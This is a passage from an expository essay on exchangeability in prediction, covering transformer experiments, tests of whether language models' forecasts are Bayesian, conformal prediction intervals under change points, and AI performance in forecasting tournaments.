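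A network trained only on sequences whose rules stay fixed within each sequence predicts as if the rules will stay fixed in later sequences too. Feder and Urbanke trained transformers on sequences from a 64-symbol alphabet. Each symbol stood for a pair of letters, and each letter in the pair followed its own eight-state Markov chain. The transition matrices differed between sequences but stayed fixed within each one. In the test, they replaced one or both matrices after 256 symbols.

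For an exact Bayesian with the same training prior, the extra loss from two new matrices should be twice that from one. After 1,024 symbols, the predicted extra loss was 0.345 bits per symbol, and the transformer's was 0.350. Any forecaster that handles the two letters separately and in the same way would show this doubling, but the transformer's loss also stayed close to the exact Bayesian's before and after the change. The old data were still raising the transformer's loss 768 symbols later, as they do for an observer with exchangeable credences after a single break.

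### Sources missing from training

Feder and Urbanke also shuffled the 64 labels, so that the letters no longer followed separate chains. A Bayesian who is certain of separate chains can only find the pair that fits best, like the agent who excluded biases between 0.6 and 0.8 and settled near 0.6. In one test, they calculated that such a forecaster would go on losing 2.237 bits per symbol forever, compared with one who knew the source. After 1,024 symbols, the exact Bayesian was losing 2.299 bits and a two-layer transformer 2.309, so a longer sequence would not have helped either much.

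Small networks can also miss structure in their training data. In another experiment, the assignment of 16 labels to pairs of letters changed with every sequence, so the network had to infer it each time. After 1,024 symbols, two-layer transformers lost about 0.14 bits per symbol, slightly more than the 0.124 lost by a Bayesian predictor that ignored the pairs. Eight-layer transformers with more training lost 0.040, compared with 0.038 for a Bayesian predictor whose model included the pair structure.

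These networks had at most 26 million parameters and received data only from artificial sources. Feder and Urbanke add that a network can match a Bayesian's loss without computing a posterior internally.

### Whether language models respect exchangeability

Nobody knows the exact mixture behind a language model's training text, so researchers have to test its forecasts indirectly. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, use a consequence of exchangeability. Given the first $n$ outcomes, an agent with exchangeable credences must satisfy

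$$P(x_{n+1}=a\mid x_1,\dots,x_n)=P(x_{n+k}=a\mid x_1,\dots,x_n)$$

for every $k$, because swapping the two later outcomes changes nothing. They call this the *martingale property*.

In one test, language models saw 50 coin tosses and then generated more. The frequency of heads should not drift, on average, as a model generates more tosses. Over 25 generated tosses, most models behaved like a Bayesian with a uniform prior, though GPT-4 failed for two of the three coin biases. Failures were more common over 100 generated tosses. With normally distributed numbers, every model in the main test except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed when the data described patients in words.

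The researchers then tested whether the models' uncertainty shrank as it should. They had each model continue the same record many times and measured how much the frequency of heads varied between continuations. As the record grew, this variation fell more slowly for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 than it would for a Bayesian. GPT-3.5 was also overconfident after only a few tosses. Mistral 7B and the largest GPT-3 came closer to Bayesian behavior.

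The tests by Falck and colleagues support the claim that the models' forecasts are not exchangeable, which is narrower than their conclusion that in-context learning is not Bayesian. A model that forecasts one item at a time assigns a probability to every finite string, and its later forecasts are conditional probabilities under that same assignment. The observer with 1% credence in strict alternation also violates the martingale property, since after 20 alternating tosses that observer is nearly certain of heads next and tails after that. Most text is not exchangeable, so a good mixture predictor for text should give weight to patterns that depend on order.

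Some of the failures may simply be mistakes. Falck and colleagues note that small chances of error add up over a long continuation. If a model has a 1% chance of error at each step, it will make at least one error in 22% of 25-toss continuations and 63% of 100-toss continuations. All these models date from 2023 or earlier, so their scores are poor evidence about current models.

*LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) accepts that reordering a set of examples can change a model's forecasts, which rules out exact exchangeability. But if the model's forecasts stay close to a Bayesian predictor's on the sequence it actually sees, its total log loss stays close to that predictor's too.

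The symmetry matters more when we want to know how uncertain a model is. *Exchangeable Sequence Models Quantify Uncertainty Over Latent Concepts* (Ye and Namkoong, 2024) draws on de Finetti's view that uncertainty about a parameter is uncertainty about observations not yet made. If a model has learned Laplace's rule and has seen 7 heads in 10 tosses, we can have it generate 10,000 more tosses, record the frequency of heads, and start again from the same ten. The frequencies vary from run to run with a standard deviation of about 0.13, which is the posterior standard deviation of the coin's bias. If the model's forecasts drift as it generates, this variation no longer measures posterior uncertainty about the bias.

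Ye and Namkoong tried several ways of making transformers exchangeable. The most effective one restricted which earlier items the network can use at each step, and it gave large improvements with 41 times fewer parameters. They apply exchangeability to whole documents or question-and-answer pairs, since the order of words within a document matters.

### Intervals with guaranteed coverage

Conformal prediction needs exchangeability in the data but not in the forecaster. It puts a prediction set $C_n$ around any forecaster's predictions, and Datta, Polson and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction = Bayes?*, state its guarantee as

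$$P(Y_{n+1}\in C_n)\ge 1-\alpha$$

for every sample size $n$ and every exchangeable distribution of the data.

In a simple version, we fix a forecasting rule in advance and record the size of its error in 99 cases. If these cases and the next one are exchangeable, the next error is equally likely to have any rank among the hundred, as in Vovk's tests. The chance that it exceeds the 90th smallest earlier error is therefore at most 10%, so an interval that extends by that amount on either side of the prediction contains the outcome with probability at least 90%.

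One change point is enough to break the guarantee. Suppose we have 1,000 past errors, normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 1. The 90% interval extends about 1.64 on either side of the prediction. If the standard deviation then doubles, the interval contains the next outcome only about 59% of the time. If we keep recomputing the interval with all errors weighted equally, coverage is still only 81% after 1,000 new cases.

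We can correct for this by discounting old errors, as an agent can discount old tosses. With a factor of 0.98 per case, coverage returns to about 81% after 35 cases instead of 1,000. But the interval then depends on fewer errors, so it fluctuates more.

Another correction adjusts the interval after every hit or miss. Suppose we want to miss 10% of the time. We keep a working miss rate $a_t$, use it to set the interval, and update it by

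$$a_{t+1}=a_t+\gamma(0.1-e_t),$$

where $e_t$ is 1 after a miss and 0 after a hit. A miss lowers the working rate and so widens the next interval. If $a_t$ falls to zero or below, we use an infinite interval, which cannot miss, and if it reaches 1 we use an empty one, which always does. The working rate therefore stays within a range of width $1+\gamma$. Adding up the updates shows that after $T$ steps the actual share of misses is within $(1+\gamma)/(\gamma T)$ of 10%. With $\gamma=0.01$ and 10,000 steps, this is about one percentage point, whatever the data do.

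This guarantee applies only to average coverage over time. A forecaster who gives an infinite interval on nine days out of ten and an empty one on the tenth achieves 90% coverage without forecasting anything. Even with exchangeable data, correct coverage doesn't mean that the intervals narrow as data accumulate. If somebody predicts every day's temperature with the average for the whole year, more data will give a better estimate of how wide the interval should be, but the interval will stay wide.

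Datta and colleagues argue that conformal intervals should not be treated as beliefs to update, partly because the intervals depend on which cases are in the sample. Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 1 in easy cases and 2 in hard ones. If the sample has equal numbers of each, the 90% interval extends about 2.6 on either side of the prediction and covers 99% of easy cases and 81% of hard ones. If the sample has only hard cases, the interval extends about 3.3 on either side, although nothing about the hard cases has changed.

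They also consider Hill's rule, which assigns probabilities by rank. After $n$ observations, the next one has probability $1/(n+1)$ of falling in each of the $n+1$ gaps between or beyond them. No countably additive exchangeable probability function can follow this rule, even for two observations, because the rule gives the second an even chance of being larger than the first, whatever the first is.

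Suppose an agent treats two measurements as exchangeable and gives the second a 50% chance of being larger than the first, whatever the first is. If the agent gives each measurement a 1% probability of exceeding 100, the probability that the first exceeds 100 and the second is larger still is 0.5%. By exchangeability, the probability that the second exceeds 100 and the first is larger still is also 0.5%. Both measurements exceed 100 in either case, so these cases account for the whole 1%, and there is no probability left for one measurement to exceed 100 without the other. The same argument works for every threshold, so the two measurements would have to be equal, which contradicts the 50% chance that the second is larger.

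This is a good reason not to treat conformal intervals as posterior distributions, but it does not affect their coverage. Datta and colleagues also show that conformal and Bayesian forecasts agree only on a meagre set, but this result matters less, for the reason Huttegger gave against Belot. They advise carrying forward the probabilities of an ordinary model and using conformal intervals as a final check.

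### Tournaments about one-off events

Forecasting tournaments ask about events that happen only once, such as whether a particular law will pass. Metaculus (2026), which runs such tournaments, reported in February 2026 that people were still ahead of AI systems and projected that AI could overtake its professional forecasters by mid-2027. An AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time on 5 September 2026, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* also reports that AI models took the top two places.

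The result fits the Forecasting Research Institute's finding in July that AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters on the institute's own questions, as Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) recounts. Its author, who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, nevertheless considers the tournaments closer to exhibition matches than to strict head-to-head tests.

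A single outcome reveals little about a forecaster's skill. Suppose each event has a 0.7 chance of happening, and one forecaster always says 0.7 while another always says 0.6. Even if the events are independent, it takes about 210 questions on average before the outcomes favour the better forecaster by 100 to 1. The winner of a tournament with hundreds of entrants has usually been lucky as well as skilful. Three AIs in the top five are better evidence of AI forecasting skill than one AI winner, though how much better depends on how many entrants were AIs.

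A forecaster can predict a one-off event by comparing it with similar earlier events. Telling the Future argues that the main advantage of AI systems is that they can base almost every part of a forecast on historical frequencies and detailed analysis. Using such a frequency means treating the new event as roughly exchangeable with the old ones, so good forecasting scores suggest that the systems often choose suitable comparisons.

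Nobody knows the true chance of a one-off event, so the scores can't show that forecasts converge to the true chances. Hindustan Times attributes much of the improvement in the AIs' scores to companies building larger models. The scores did not rise because one agent had watched a single process for longer. Developers can also give a system only the information available at some past date and test it repeatedly on old questions. This helps with new questions to the extent that they resemble the old ones.

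Conditional questions, such as how a policy would affect crime if a government adopted it, may be different enough for this to fail. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on such questions in a Forecasting Research Institute test about a year earlier. Experts there expected gradual improvement but thought the systems were still behind the best human forecasters on them.
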